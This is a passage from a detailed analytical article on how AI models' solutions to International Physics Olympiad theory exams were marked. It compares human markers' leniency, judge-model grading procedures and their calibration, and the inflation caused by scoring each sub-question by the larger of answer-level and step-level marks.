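The score of 30 out of 30 is therefore the agent's, and Gemini 3.1 Pro alone would probably score lower on average. Huang marked only the final solutions but also reports these hidden errors. A human marker who saw only the final versions would have no reason to suspect the errors.

### Four lenient rules behind a perfect score

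Huang describes four rules for marking good solutions that did not match the official scheme. All four favour the solver, though most physicists would probably find them reasonable.

Under Huang's rule, a solution may skip a minor step if an expert can easily fill it in. Huang asked the model for as much detail as possible, which made skipped steps much rarer but did not eliminate them. They can matter in sub-question A.4 of the galaxy problem, which treats the proton in a hydrogen atom as if it circled the electron and asks for the resulting magnetic field. IPhO's scheme gives 0.1 for the period of the orbit, 0.2 for the electric current, 0.1 for the field of a current loop and 0.1 for combining them. A solution that directly writes the current as the charge times the speed divided by the circumference never states the period. A literal marker would give it 0.4 out of 0.5, while a marker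 following Huang's rule would presumably give it 0.5.

Under Huang's rule, an agent that uses a very different method from the official one gets full marks if an expert can verify the solution without filling any gaps. In A.4, a solver could use the formula for the magnetic field of a single moving charge and get the same answer in one line, without using a period, current or loop. The scheme has no separate marks for this approach, so a marker who followed it literally might give only the 0.1 for the final result. Huang's rule is close to official practice here. IPhO's scheme allows an "equivalent method" for some lines, and in B.3 the official solution allows any way of finding the gravitational field.

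A precise description can earn the marks for a drawing. Huang lists three sub-questions that need this rule, which are C.5 of the galaxy problem (0.5 marks for drawing) and B.1 (0.3) and C.3 (1.5) of the clock problem. The list leaves out B.2 of the clock problem, which asks for a labelled graph worth 1.4 marks, so 3.7 marks in total depend on accepting words or formulas in place of drawings. The medallists who marked GPT-5 for Zhao and colleagues also gave it credit for some figures that it described unambiguously. A strict marker could object that B.1 requires contestants to colour the mercury that adds to the weight of the tube, and that IPhO's scheme gives only 0.1 of the 0.3 marks for a correct formula if the coloured area is wrong.

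Finally, Huang does not deduct marks for results that the question never asked for. Sub-question D.4 of the galaxy problem concerns modified Newtonian dynamics, or MOND, which changes Newton's second law at very low accelerations and can reproduce the rotation of galaxies without dark matter. Contestants have to "determine v_c(r) for all values of r", the orbital speed at every distance r from the centre of a uniform ball of mass M. Outside the ball, the speed satisfies

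v_c⁴ − (GM/r) v_c² − a₀GM = 0

where G is the gravitational constant and a₀ is the acceleration below which the theory departs from Newton's. This is a quadratic equation in v_c², with the solution

v_c² = ½ [GM/r + √((GM/r)² + 4a₀GM)]

One question, worth 0.9 marks, asks only for the speed v_c(r). The official scheme reserves 0.1 marks for the behaviour of v_c when r is very large and 0.1 for its behaviour when r is close to zero. All five of the agent's solutions derive the speed correctly, but not all of them work out these limits. Huang gave all five full marks because the question doesn't ask for the limits.

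On a literal reading of the marking scheme, a solution that omits both limits gets 0.7 for D.4 and at most 29.8 for the exam. At least one of the five perfect scores would then fall below 30, though none would fall below 29.8. The missing limits take little work to find. At large distances, the term GM/r becomes negligible and the speed approaches (a₀GM)^(1/4), which contestants have already found in D.3. Near the centre, the speed is proportional to r^(3/4), which takes another line or two of algebra.

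Huang's reading of the question seems right, but contestants may not have been marked according to it. The delegation leaders had approved a scheme containing these two lines, and a student who stopped at the general formula probably lost 0.2 marks unless a leader recovered them in moderation. In a comparison with students, the agent should lose those marks too. This would not change the ranking, since the best contestant scored 29.2 on the theory exam, according to Zhao and colleagues.

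The rule on drawings affects far more marks. A marker who rejected every described figure, as well as the missing limits, could lower the agent's score to about 26 even without penalising any skipped steps. Hardly anyone would want to mark so harshly, because doing so would mostly measure whether the model can produce an image. But the agent's score depends on this choice, so it is not directly comparable with scores from teams that treat drawings differently.

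### Medallists who marked more strictly

The medallists praised several of GPT-5's early derivations in the galaxy problem as essentially perfect. In the clock problem, however, they gave it 0 out of 1 on each of C.1 and C.2, although it had written detailed equations. According to Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5 missed a constraint on the total force and did not work through the necessary cases. Its later equations followed from one another but described the wrong physical situation. These two zeros account for about a quarter of the 8.2 marks it lost on the exam.

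The constraint is presumably that, as in the official solution, one cable gains exactly as much force as the other loses when mercury moves between the cistern and the tube. But the IPhO's scheme gives no marks for stating this. In C.1, it gives 0.1 for labelling the mercury levels, 0.1 for expressing the change in volume or mass, 0.2 for conservation of mercury, 0.2 for the height difference that the pressure supports, 0.2 for two steps about friction, and 0.2 for the answer. Under the IPhO's general rules, a marker adds up the marks for whatever is correct. A literal zero would mean that GPT-5's detailed equations contained none of these items, which would be surprising but is possible if it badly misunderstood the apparatus. A solution with only the conservation law and the height difference should get 0.4 in C.1, and the same two items are worth another 0.4 in C.2.

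The medallists may have applied a stricter principle, which some olympiads state openly. The general marking scheme of the International Olympiad on Astronomy and Astrophysics, IOAA (2023), gives no points to a solution based on an incorrect physical concept, even if the answer is correct, and takes off half the marks for a correct answer without detailed working. Such rules are arguably better for finding out whether a model understands a problem, but they are less suitable for comparing its score with those of students marked under the IPhO's rules.

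Two lower-stakes decisions in the galaxy problem are also hard to match to the scheme. One is the 0.3 out of 0.5 for B.2, mentioned above, where the medallists objected to the point that GPT-5 read off the curve. IPhO's scheme gives 0.1 for the reading and 0.1 for the resulting mass. If the medallists had carried the reading error forward, GPT-5 would have lost only the reading mark and scored 0.4. They seem to have marked the mass as wrong because it fell outside the official tolerance.

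The medallists gave GPT-5 0.3 out of 0.6 for C.4, commenting that its formulas were strong but its readings of the peaks were off. The readings are worth 0.2. If they were all wrong and the rest was consistent with them, a marker who carried the error forward would give 0.4. A marker who didn't would give 0.1, or 0.2 if the distances happened to fall within their tolerance. The medallists may have given partial credit for the readings or found another mistake, but the total for the whole sub-question isn't enough to tell which.

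### Checks that human marking still needs

Gemini 2.5 Pro has two human-marked scores on this exam, which differ by 2.7 marks. Qiu and colleagues' experts gave it an average of 21.4 over five runs, and Zhao and colleagues' medallists gave it 24.1 for what appears to be a single run. With a standard deviation of 1.1 between runs, a difference this large would be unusual under the same conditions. The conditions probably differed, since the teams prepared the exam separately. The prompts, the figures, the strictness of the markers and luck could all have contributed. The teams could have measured the difference in strictness by marking some of each other's solutions.

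None of the three papers reports independent double marking, in which two people mark the same solution separately and then compare. At the IPhO, the organisers' markers and the delegation leaders do this for every student. Zhao and colleagues' medallists discussed their marks, which should catch oversights, but they produced one joint score. The team's records include no labels for disagreements, so we can't tell how often the two would have differed. The ± figures in Qiu and colleagues' results measure variation between runs rather than between markers. A consistently generous marker would raise the score of every run without widening the spread.

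The papers do not report blinding either. Huang had one system and one marker, who had also built the system, so blinding was hardly possible. Qiu and colleagues could have blinded the marking fairly easily by removing the labels and shuffling the solutions. Blinding would also have been more useful in their study, because their main result compares a model with their own agent. The agent's gain of 2.1 marks equals about 14 average scoring points per exam. Bias seems unlikely to explain all of it, but an expert who knows which solution came from the agent may read an unclear step more generously. The agent also beat the median gold medallist's theory score of 22.8 by only 0.7 marks, or about five average scoring points.

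In chemistry, some of Zhao and colleagues' grading files contain comments on both a model's answer and the score a program gave it. The medallists therefore saw the program's score in at least some cases, and it may have influenced their marks if they saw it before marking.

Published mark sheets would let outsiders check individual decisions. Qiu and colleagues' paper gives averages for each part, which show where the agent lost marks in the clock problem but not which lines it missed. Zhao and colleagues describe a file with 200 physics scores, one for each of five models on each of 40 sub-questions, and comments on 85 of them. That is more detailed, but as C.4 shows, a score for a sub-question can still leave unclear how the markers reached it. Huang published all five of the agent's solutions to each problem, along with the code, the prompts and the marking schemes. Even for a perfect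 score, a mark sheet could show where the agent got marks for a skipped step or a drawing it only described.

The markers' stake in the result also differs between the studies. Huang designed the agent, corrected the exam, set the marking rules and awarded the marks, and Google DeepMind provided computing credits. This is like an IPhO delegation leader marking a student's paper with no organisers to disagree. The experts in Qiu and colleagues' study marked their own team's agent, whether or not they were authors themselves. Zhao and colleagues had less at stake in any particular model's marks, since they compared models from several other organisations.

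The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) provides an example of more independent marking. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that IMO coordinators, who settle the marks of student solutions, had officially graded solutions from its Gemini Deep Think system by the same criteria. The system scored 35 out of 42 points, with full marks on five of the six problems. None of the three IPhO studies had official marking, but Huang's 15 solutions are public, so two experienced IPhO markers could mark them independently, with and without the lenient rules.

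## Marking by a judge model

Yu and colleagues ran 30 models eight times each on the IPhO 2025 theory exam. Each attempt has about 200 scoring points, so this exam alone required nearly 50,000 marking decisions, and their dataset contains thirteen exams. Few teams could pay medallists to do twelve times as much marking as Qiu and colleagues' experts did, so Yu and colleagues used a judge model, a language model that grades another model's solutions. Zhao and colleagues did the same in 2026 with newer judges and a more detailed procedure.

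### One prompt for each scoring point

In Yu and colleagues' dataset, every line of the marking scheme has the form "Award xx pt if the answer ...". A program sends each line to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in a separate prompt with the question and the whole solution. The prompt describes the model as an expert grader of physics competitions and instructs it to award points strictly according to that line. The model must reply with a single number, such as 1.0, 0.5 or 0.0, and any added words make the reply invalid. The program adds the numbers to get the step-level score, which the team later combines with a score for the final answer.

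Sub-question C.1 of the galaxy problem therefore needs five calls. In one, the judge checks for Newton's second law or an equivalent method, in another for the projection on the z axis, and so on. Each call leaves out the marks from the other four. This helps because a marker who has just seen three good lines may be too generous with the fourth. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026), which tested models as graders of undergraduate work, reports that isolating the grading context to prevent such halo effects brought recent models into line with human marking standards.

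However, the prompt leaves out much of what a human marker would have, including the official solution, the other lines of the scheme and any mention of errors carried forward. The contestant in C.1 who forgets a factor 2 should lose only 0.1 marks. But the judge's prompt for the equation near the plane contains only the official expression, with its factor 2, and an instruction to be strict. The judge would probably give 0 for this equation and 0 for the frequency ω₀, so the solution would get 0.2 instead of 0.4. A capable model might allow for the carried error without being told to, but it might not do so on every call.

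Solutions that use unusual methods present a similar difficulty. The one-line solution to A.4 of the galaxy problem doesn't give the orbital period or the current, and two of the judge model's calls check for these.

The example replies also don't fit IPhO schemes well, because most lines in those schemes are worth 0.1 or 0.2. A judge that replied 1.0 to mean "fully satisfied" would award five or ten times the marks available for such a line. A program could prevent this by capping each line's score at its value, but the paper doesn't mention a cap.

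Asking the judge for only a number keeps its replies short and easy to add up, but a 0 doesn't show whether the judge overlooked an equation, failed to recognise an equivalent form or found a real mistake. Anyone who doubts the mark has to grade the line again. Written reasons would also help the team find lines of the scheme that are too vague for a machine to apply. Writing them before the mark would give the model a chance to work through the algebra, which some versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash do internally. Yu and colleagues call the version that was tested on the exams "Gemini-2.5-Flash-Thinking" and the judge "Gemini-2.5-Flash", so the judge may have replied without working anything out first.

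### Matching totals, mismatched parts

Yu and colleagues checked their judge on the IPhO 2024 theory exam, with one solution by Gemini 2.5 Pro and one by Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. A human expert marked both, and so did two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's older GPT-4o. These are the expert's marks and the judges' step-level scores:

| Part | Gemini 2.5 Pro: expert | Flash judge | GPT-4o judge | Claude 4 Sonnet: expert | Flash judge | GPT-4o judge |
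|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1, A | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Problem 1, B | 4.4 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| Problem 2, A | 5.2 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Problem 2, B | 4.3 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Problem 3, A | 4.1 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Problem 3, B | 3.8 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Total | 24.8 | 24.6 | 18.9 | 18.7 | 18.3 | 14.3 |

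The paper reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash comes within one mark of the expert, which is true of the totals: they differ by only 0.2 and 0.4. But the total for Gemini 2.5 Pro's solution is close because larger differences on individual parts nearly cancel. Those differences are 0, +1.6, −0.5, −0.5, +0.2 and −1.0, with an average size of 0.63 marks. If errors of these sizes had random signs, the total would typically be off by about 2 marks. For Claude 4 Sonnet's solution, the average size is 0.40 and the typical error in the total would be about 1.3.

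An error of 2 marks could easily change the order of the seven models that score between 23.5 and 25.9 on this exam in the same paper. Averaging over eight runs removes much of the random error, but not a consistent bias towards certain lines. In Problem 2, the judge was stricter than the expert on both parts of both solutions, by 1.0 marks in total for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.4 for Claude 4 Sonnet. This pattern fits a consistent bias, but with only two solutions it may be chance.

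The largest error is in part B of Problem 1, where the judge gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 1.6 marks more than the expert did. The team stores each score next to its line of the marking scheme, so its files should show which lines account for the difference, but they can't show why the judge awarded the marks.

GPT-4o was a much worse judge. It marked the two solutions 5.9 and 4.4 marks too low. Ten of its twelve part scores were below the expert's, so its errors hardly cancelled. GPT-4o also did badly at solving the exam, scoring 9.4 marks against 23.9 for the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Yu and colleagues argue that such a weak solver is unsuitable as a grader at this level, although earlier studies often used it. GPT-4o still ranked the two solutions correctly, so a judge can be good enough to compare models even when its marks out of 30 are misleading.

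The comparison uses one attempt by each of two models, and the paper does not identify the expert or state whether the expert marked without seeing the judges' scores. Yu and colleagues presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Their slides still describe grading both answers and steps with the official schemes, but they do not name the judge or give a new comparison with human marks. Some results have changed; for example, the slides put every model below 66% on optics questions, whereas the 2025 paper gave a limit of 55%.

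### Asking the judge for evidence

Zhao and colleagues' judge marks a whole sub-question in one call. It receives the question with its figures described in words, the official answer and detailed solution, the marking scheme, the maximum mark and the model's response. It returns a total and a sub-score for each criterion, along with evidence, deductions and a confidence level. A program then checks the format and lowers any score above its maximum. This would stop the faulty scheme for the champagne cork from giving a model more marks than the sub-question is worth.

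Under the prompt, the judge must credit only explicit claims that it can check, and must not fill in missing figures or intermediate results. When an error carries forward, later work can still earn marks if the solver has committed to a specific, coherent intermediate result and the rest follows from it. The contestant with the missing factor of 2 in C.1 should therefore get 0.4, and the judge's evidence should show which equation lost the mark.

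For four competitions held in 2026, including that year's IPhO, the team used a stricter procedure. The judge, now always Gemini 3.5 Flash, must quote the passage that earns each mark and return a total equal to the sum of its sub-scores. If a reply breaks a rule, the program rejects it and prompts the judge again, up to six times. The judge also receives images of the official question and solution pages when they are available.

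A quotation lets a physicist check the mark in seconds, though it doesn't prove that the mark is right, since a model can quote a real equation and misjudge it. With Yu and colleagues' judge, the physicist has to search several pages of working for something that may not be there.

*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) cites earlier findings that detailed schemes and solutions can make grading less accurate, because models often defer to the supplied text instead of checking the physics. The official solution to B.3 of the champagne problem contains a wrong formula, so a judge that defers to it could mark a correct answer down. Zhao and colleagues' prompt makes this more likely when page images are attached, because it tells the judge to treat the official scheme as authoritative.

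### Tuning and testing on the same answers

Medallists had marked five models' answers to IPhO 2025 and the 2025 chemistry olympiad (IChO). To test their judge, Zhao and colleagues had Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro each mark the same answers. For every model on both exams, each judge's total was within one mark of the medallists'.

As in Yu and colleagues' test, differences on individual answers partly cancel in the totals. On the 200 physics answers (five models on 40 sub-questions), Gemini 3.1 Pro's marks differed from the medallists' by an average of 0.066 and Gemini 3.5 Flash's by 0.069, a little under 10% of the marks available. The correlation with the medallists' marks was 0.83 for both judges. Over 40 sub-questions, the differences add up to about 2.7 marks per exam, so at least 1.7 marks must cancel for the total to come within one mark of the medallists' total.

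This is still better than Yu and colleagues' judge, whose differences added up to 3.8 and 2.4 marks. Those figures compare only six large parts per exam, which hides many errors that cancelled out within a part. The comparison is rough because the exams and solutions differ.

A bigger problem is that the team developed the judge on these same answers. The paper says the judge reached this level of agreement only after the team had packaged expert rationales for it, required structured sub-scores and kept special rules for known difficult cases. The paper doesn't say whether the rationales came from the medallists' comments on the five models' answers. If they did, and the judge saw them while marking, it already had some of the expert judgements it was supposed to match. Even if it didn't see them, the team could still adjust the procedure until the scores matched. The reported agreement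 is therefore probably higher than the judge would achieve on new answers.

The team could have avoided this by tuning the judge on three models' answers and testing it on the other two. It could also have asked the medallists to mark a few IPhO 2026 solutions. The paper recommends such spot checks for high-stakes comparisons on other contests, but its expert marking covers only the two 2025 exams. There is therefore no published comparison with human marks for the stricter 2026 judge, which uses page images and compulsory quotations.

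The five models' answers were also much weaker than most of those the judge now marks. The medallists gave them between 15.2 and 24.1 out of 30, while the judge has since given Gemini 3.1 Pro 29.45 on the same exam. Marking a nearly perfect solution is a different task because the judge has to find the rare line that doesn't deserve its mark. A judge that gave full marks to everything would look very accurate on such solutions.

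### The same answers, marked again

Zhao and colleagues also measured how much the mark depends on the judge. They had six models mark the same set of Gemini 3.5 Flash's answers to IPhO 2026 and IChO 2026, three times each. The ± figures are standard deviations across the three rounds.

| Judge | IPhO 2026, out of 30 | IChO 2026, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.75 ± 0.00 | 56.01 ± 0.52 |
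| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.75 ± 1.00 | 56.46 ± 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.08 ± 1.16 | 56.74 ± 0.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.25 ± 0.87 | 57.10 ± 0.19 |
| Qwen3.7-Max (text only) | 27.75 ± 1.00 | 54.44 ± 0.82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (text only) | 28.08 ± 0.58 | 54.76 ± 1.57 |

Each judge model marked the same answers in three rounds and gave the same mark every time on 90% to 97% of the sub-questions, depending on the judge. The team's version of IPhO 2026 has only 23 sub-questions, worth 1.3 marks each on average, so a single changed mark can still shift the total noticeably. Claude Opus 4.7's standard deviation of 1.16, for example, would result if two rounds gave the same total and the third was 2 marks lower. The average totals also differ by up to 2 marks between judges.

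The judges also differ in leniency. In a separate test on 50 chemistry answers that depend on molecular structure, Zhao and colleagues compared four judges with human experts. One judge gave at least half a point too much on 5 of the answers, and the other three did so on 8, 9 and 21.

A judge model may also show self-preference, the tendency to overrate its own answers or those of related models. Gemini models do the marking in both studies, and a Gemini model has the highest overall score in both. Related models may also make the same mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro often gave the force in the clock problem the wrong sign, and a judge prone to the same error could miss it, although the official solution should make it easier to catch.

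The table gives mixed evidence on whether judges favour their own answers. On IPhO 2026, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave its own answers more marks than any other judge did, and about 1 mark more than the average of the other three judges that saw the page images. On IChO 2026, it gave its own answers fewer marks than each of those three did. Yu and colleagues' comparison doesn't suggest favouritism either, since their Gemini judge was slightly stricter than the expert on both models' solutions. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on the four 2026 competitions, the Gemini judge gave the highest average score to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Neither team has run a proper test, which would need answers from several model families, with each judge and human experts marking all of them.

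In the IPhO 2026 results, Gemini 3.5 Flash, as judge, also gave exactly 29.75 marks to six of the fourteen models, which come from five different developers. All six may have missed the same quarter of a mark, or the judge may be withholding it from every model because of an error in the digitised scheme or a requirement that a text answer can't meet. A medallist could probably tell which in a few minutes.

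### Can a model grade difficult reasoning?

Huang marked by hand because he thinks even the best models cannot accurately grade the intermediate reasoning in a difficult solution when given the official marking scheme. He expects their marks to correlate with human marks but does not consider them accurate enough. As evidence, he cites Yu and colleagues' comparison on IPhO 2024 and *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), a study of mathematical proofs.

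In one of two relevant experiments, Luong and colleagues had models grade 1,000 solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad as correct, almost correct, partial or incorrect. Their grades matched those of human experts only 44% to 54% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. The models were given the problem and the proposed solution but no reference solution or marking scheme, so this result is weak evidence for or against Huang's claim.

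In the other experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro received a reference solution and grading guidelines, and graded 840 solutions by 14 models. Its average mark for each model had a correlation with the experts' average of 0.96 on the easier problems and 0.93 on the harder ones. For 170 internal systems, the correlation on the harder problems was 0.87. Each average covers 30 problems, so errors on individual solutions largely cancel. A high correlation doesn't rule out generous marking, because adding the same bonus to every model's average wouldn't change the correlation.

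Luong and colleagues also looked at individual solutions and found that the grader tends to give too many marks. It often accepts arguments that only look valid. One solution showed that A is at least as large as both B and C, then concluded that B is at least as large as C, and the grader missed the error. It can also be too harsh on unfamiliar methods. A human gave 6 out of 7 to a mostly correct solution whose key lemma left out one condition, but the grader marked the whole solution wrong. The team used human experts' marks for all its main results on proofs.

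This supports Huang's view for individual proofs. Zhao and colleagues' calibration is the best available reply for physics, since it shows small errors on single sub-questions when the judge has the official solution and scheme. The errors are probably small partly because most lines of an IPhO scheme reward a particular equation, and finding an equation in a solution is simpler than following a proof. Close agreement on IPhO marks is therefore weak evidence that a judge would notice a false inference between two correct equations.

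For lines that consist of an equation, a team may not need a judge model. *PRISM-Physics* (Zhao, 2026) maps how the steps of a solution depend on each other and uses fixed symbolic rules to decide whether two formulas are equivalent. The paper reports that its marks are closer to those of human experts. Such a program would give the same mark every time and could not favour a related model, but it would not be enough on its own for lines like "or equivalent method" or for the graphs in the clock problem.

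### A larger test on students' scripts

*Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments* (Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of machine marking in olympiad physics, and it uses students' work. GPT-5.5 marked 520 handwritten scripts from two stages of the Indian Physics Olympiad and a university course in quantum mechanics, using the official schemes, which cover partial credit, alternative methods and errors carried forward. The human marks available for comparison were unusually well checked, because a second examiner had reviewed each one and students had been able to challenge it.

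GPT-5.5 marked all the scripts twice. After the first round, the team studied the disagreements, clarified three of the marking schemes and instructed the judge to work page by page and cite the location of the evidence for each mark. The judge's totals correlated with the official ones at 0.91 to 0.97 in the first round and 0.93 to 0.96 in the second. In both rounds, the judge's top five at the final selection camp were the five students India had picked for its IPhO team, though in a different order. At the earlier stage, with 350 students and a single exam, only three of the judge's top ten were in the official top ten in the first round, compared with seven in the second.

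The marks for individual questions agreed less well. In the second round, the judge matched the official mark on 70% of the 7,058 question parts and was more than one point off on 7%. Where the examiners had given partial credit, it matched their mark only a third of the time. It also gave some credit to 20% of the answers that the examiners had marked zero. Pathak and colleagues found that the judge gave credit too easily for plausible symbols, text or diagrams, and sometimes gave too much credit for a correct-looking final answer after seriously flawed reasoning.

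Language models' solutions are typed, so a judge can read them more easily. But they tend to be fluent and complete even when they are wrong, and GPT-5.5 overrated this kind of work here. A strong model's solutions may therefore be easy to mark overall, but a judge may still overrate the wrong ones, where accurate marking matters most.

Other studies suggest that the direction of the bias depends on the instructions. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* also found that models gave slightly too much partial credit, while fully correct solutions were fairly easy to grade. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026), by contrast, the models were sometimes too harsh at first, and prompting them to give partial credit more liberally reduced the average error for every model family tested. Telling a judge model to be strict, as Yu and colleagues and Zhao and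 colleagues both do, may therefore not make its marks more accurate.

More precise schemes helped the judge mark more accurately in Pathak and colleagues' study. One scheme gave 0.5 points for drawing the correct shape of a thermodynamic cycle on a temperature-entropy graph. The judge had been given the correct graph, but it often awarded the points even when the curves bent the wrong way. Once the scheme stated how each branch should curve, the judge no longer made this error in the cases the team had identified. For a diagram in the quantum mechanics exam, the team split a vague three-point scheme into five explicit items, and the average error fell from 1.1 points to 0.4. IPhO schemes are already this detailed in most places, which should make them well suited to machine marking.

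Human markers also agree more when they have explicit criteria. Pathak and colleagues cite a study by Tang, Ambrose and Cheng in which four instructors marked 20 physics answers. On answers of middling quality, their agreement was 0.28 with a general scheme and 0.89 with a checklist, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement between judge models and experts may therefore come from inconsistency among the experts. The IPhO studies can't show how much, because they lack independent double marking.

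Pathak and colleagues revised their instructions after studying errors on the same scripts, so their second round has the same weakness as Zhao and colleagues' calibration. They acknowledge this and call for a test on an exam that played no part in the revision. They recommend using the judge as a second reader under the control of an examiner, who would use its confidence ratings to decide which marks to check first. This would catch many errors but not all, since the marks that the judge rated as less certain were much further from the official ones, but some confident marks were also wrong. At the selection camp, the judge was confident about its marks for 1,724 question parts and did not flag them for review, but 87 of these marks were more than one point off.

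## Credit for final answers and credit for steps

Comparing a final answer with the official one is much easier than judging a derivation. Yu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o check the final answers in the two IPhO 2024 solutions discussed above. Their totals differed by 0.4 marks for one solution and 1.2 for the other. When the models marked the steps, their totals differed by 5.7 and 4.0 marks. A team that wants a reproducible score therefore has a good reason to ignore the working. But IPhO schemes give a large share of the marks for working, so a score based on answers alone can be far from what a student would get for the same solution. Yu and colleagues compute both scores and keep the larger one for each question. Huang objects that this can inflate the result.

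### Three ways to mark the same solution

Answer-only scoring is still used for olympiad problems. *PhysElite* (2026) requires the solver to show a full derivation, including the governing equations and any approximations. Three judge models then receive the whole response and a reference solution, but they grade only whether the final answer is correct. A judge can return "partially correct" if a problem asks for several results, but if it asks for only one, a wrong answer earns nothing even when the working is good.

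In step-only scoring, a correct result earns only the marks the scheme assigns to that result. The human markers in the previous sections used this method, with some leniency about skipped steps.

For the answer-level score, Yu and colleagues have each model put its final answers in boxes, and a rule-based program compares them with the official answers. If they don't match, Gemini 2.5 Flash receives the question, the model's answer and the official answer, and outputs "correct" or "incorrect". This second check is meant to catch equivalent formulas and different number formats. An accepted answer earns all the marks for the question, regardless of the working. If the answer is wrong, the model keeps its step-level marks.

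Write aᵢ for the answer-level mark on sub-question i and sᵢ for the step-level mark. The mark under this rule is

mᵢ = max(aᵢ, sᵢ) = sᵢ + max(aᵢ − sᵢ, 0)

and the total for the exam is

Σ mᵢ = Σ sᵢ + Σ max(aᵢ − sᵢ, 0)

No term in the last sum can be negative, so the total is at least the step-level score. The excess is the sum of the amounts by which answer marks exceed step marks, and a sub-question where the step mark is higher doesn't reduce it. The same argument with the letters swapped shows that the total is also at least the answer-level score.

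An invented solution to sub-question C.1 of the clock problem shows how large the excess can be. The task is to find how much friction keeps the block still forever. The problem expresses the friction F_s through the quantity

ξ = (S_b + S_c) F_s / (S_b S_c p)

where S_b and S_c are the areas of the bulb and the cistern, and p is the most that atmospheric pressure rises above or falls below its normal value. The official answer is that the block never moves if ξ is greater than 2.

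Suppose a solver writes that the pressure swings from −p to +p, a change of 2p, and that this change acts on an area S_b S_c/(S_b + S_c). The solver concludes that the friction must exceed 2p S_b S_c/(S_b + S_c), so the threshold is 2. That answer is right, but the argument is wrong. The cables balance at normal pressure, so the pressure is never more than p away from balance. The factor of 2 comes from the two cables, one of which pulls harder while the other slackens by the same amount. The solver also took the area from the definition of ξ instead of deriving it from the movement of the mercury.

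Under the official scheme, this solution gets 0.2 for the threshold and 0.1 for comparing the pull with the friction. A generous marker might add 0.1 for the expression for the pull. An answer check gives it the full mark. The table combines it with two other invented solutions, one to C.2 of the clock problem with the wrong sign in the last step and a flawless one to C.1 of the galaxy problem.

| Sub-question | Marks available | Answers only | Steps only | Larger of the two |
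|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock C.1: right answer, invalid argument | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Clock C.2: valid until a final sign error | 1.0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Galaxy C.1: complete and correct | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 |

The combined score is well above the other two because each sub-question is scored with whichever kind of marking gives the solver more marks. If a team first added up the marks under each kind of marking and then took the larger total, the result would be 1.6. The rule can add more when a problem is divided into more sub-questions.

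### What the 2025 scheme gives for results

The maximum the rule can add depends on how many marks the official scheme allots to working. In the clock problem, the IPhO scheme allots marks for the formulas, numbers and conditions that the question asks for, for drawings and graphs, and for intermediate steps.

| Clock problem | Requested results | Drawings and graphs | Working |
|---|---|---|---|
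| Part A: submerged tube | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Part B: two-part tube | 0.3 | 1.7 | 0 |
| C.1: friction threshold | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| C.2: pull of the cables | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| C.3: the two regimes | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| C.4: maximum energy | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C.5: energy ratio | 0.5 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Total | 3.3 | 3.2 | 3.5 |

Only about a third of the marks are for working, and all of those are in Part C. In Part A, every mark is for something the question asked for, so a step-level score is the same as an answer-level score with partial credit. Part A covers some real physics, including when mercury or water starts to boil at low pressure, but the scheme has no separate marks for the reasoning.

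The galaxy problem gives roughly 4.5 marks for results, 0.5 for drawing and 5.0 for working, although a few lines of the marking scheme could be classified differently. If a solver submitted perfect results and drawings for both problems but no working, a marker who followed the schemes literally would give 6.5 for the clock and 5.0 for the galaxy. Under Yu and colleagues' rule, each solution would get 10, provided the grader could check the drawings.

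These differences matter only for solutions with gaps or mistakes, and for results that a solver can reach without the intended argument. Some questions print all or part of the result, so checking that part of the answer tests very little. For example, sub-question A.2 of the galaxy problem asks contestants to show that the radius of an electron's orbit is n² times the smallest radius, and B.3 gives the form of the velocity formula they have to derive.

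### What olympiad rules give for a bare answer

Yu and colleagues justify full credit for correct answers on the grounds that it follows "human grading conventions", but the general rules for the theory exam in IPhO (2022) contradict this. Under those rules, a correct final formula or intermediate result earns no marks if the contestant simply writes it down, unless it is simple enough to derive from the basic laws in one's head. Marks for a numerical value, usually 0.1, also depend on a correct formula.

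The astronomy olympiad's rules, described above, are gentler on missing working, but they don't give full credit for a bare answer either.

The 2022 solutions also include a wrong argument that gives the right number. Contestants have to find the force on one of two iron-like plates with a disc magnet between them, which they can do by working out how the energy changes as the gap widens. If they count the energy of the magnetic field but forget the energy of the magnet in that field, they get the right size for the force, 210 newtons, but the wrong sign, so the plates repel instead of attracting. IPhO's scheme deducts 0.5 of the 1.5 marks for this mistake, including the 0.1 for the number. A program that checked only the size of the force would give all 1.5.

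In another sub-question from that year, about the field near the end of a long chain of magnets, a contestant can miss a sign change in an integral and still get the correct field because the extra terms cancel. The official solution calls this derivation technically wrong but doesn't specify a deduction.

In practice, human markers probably give full marks for most correct answers. A student who reaches a complicated formula has usually done the physics, and few markers would search a plausible derivation for reasons to deduct 0.1. But human markers can see the derivation, whereas Yu and colleagues' rule gives full marks even when the derivation is missing or plainly wrong.

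### Marks without an accepted answer

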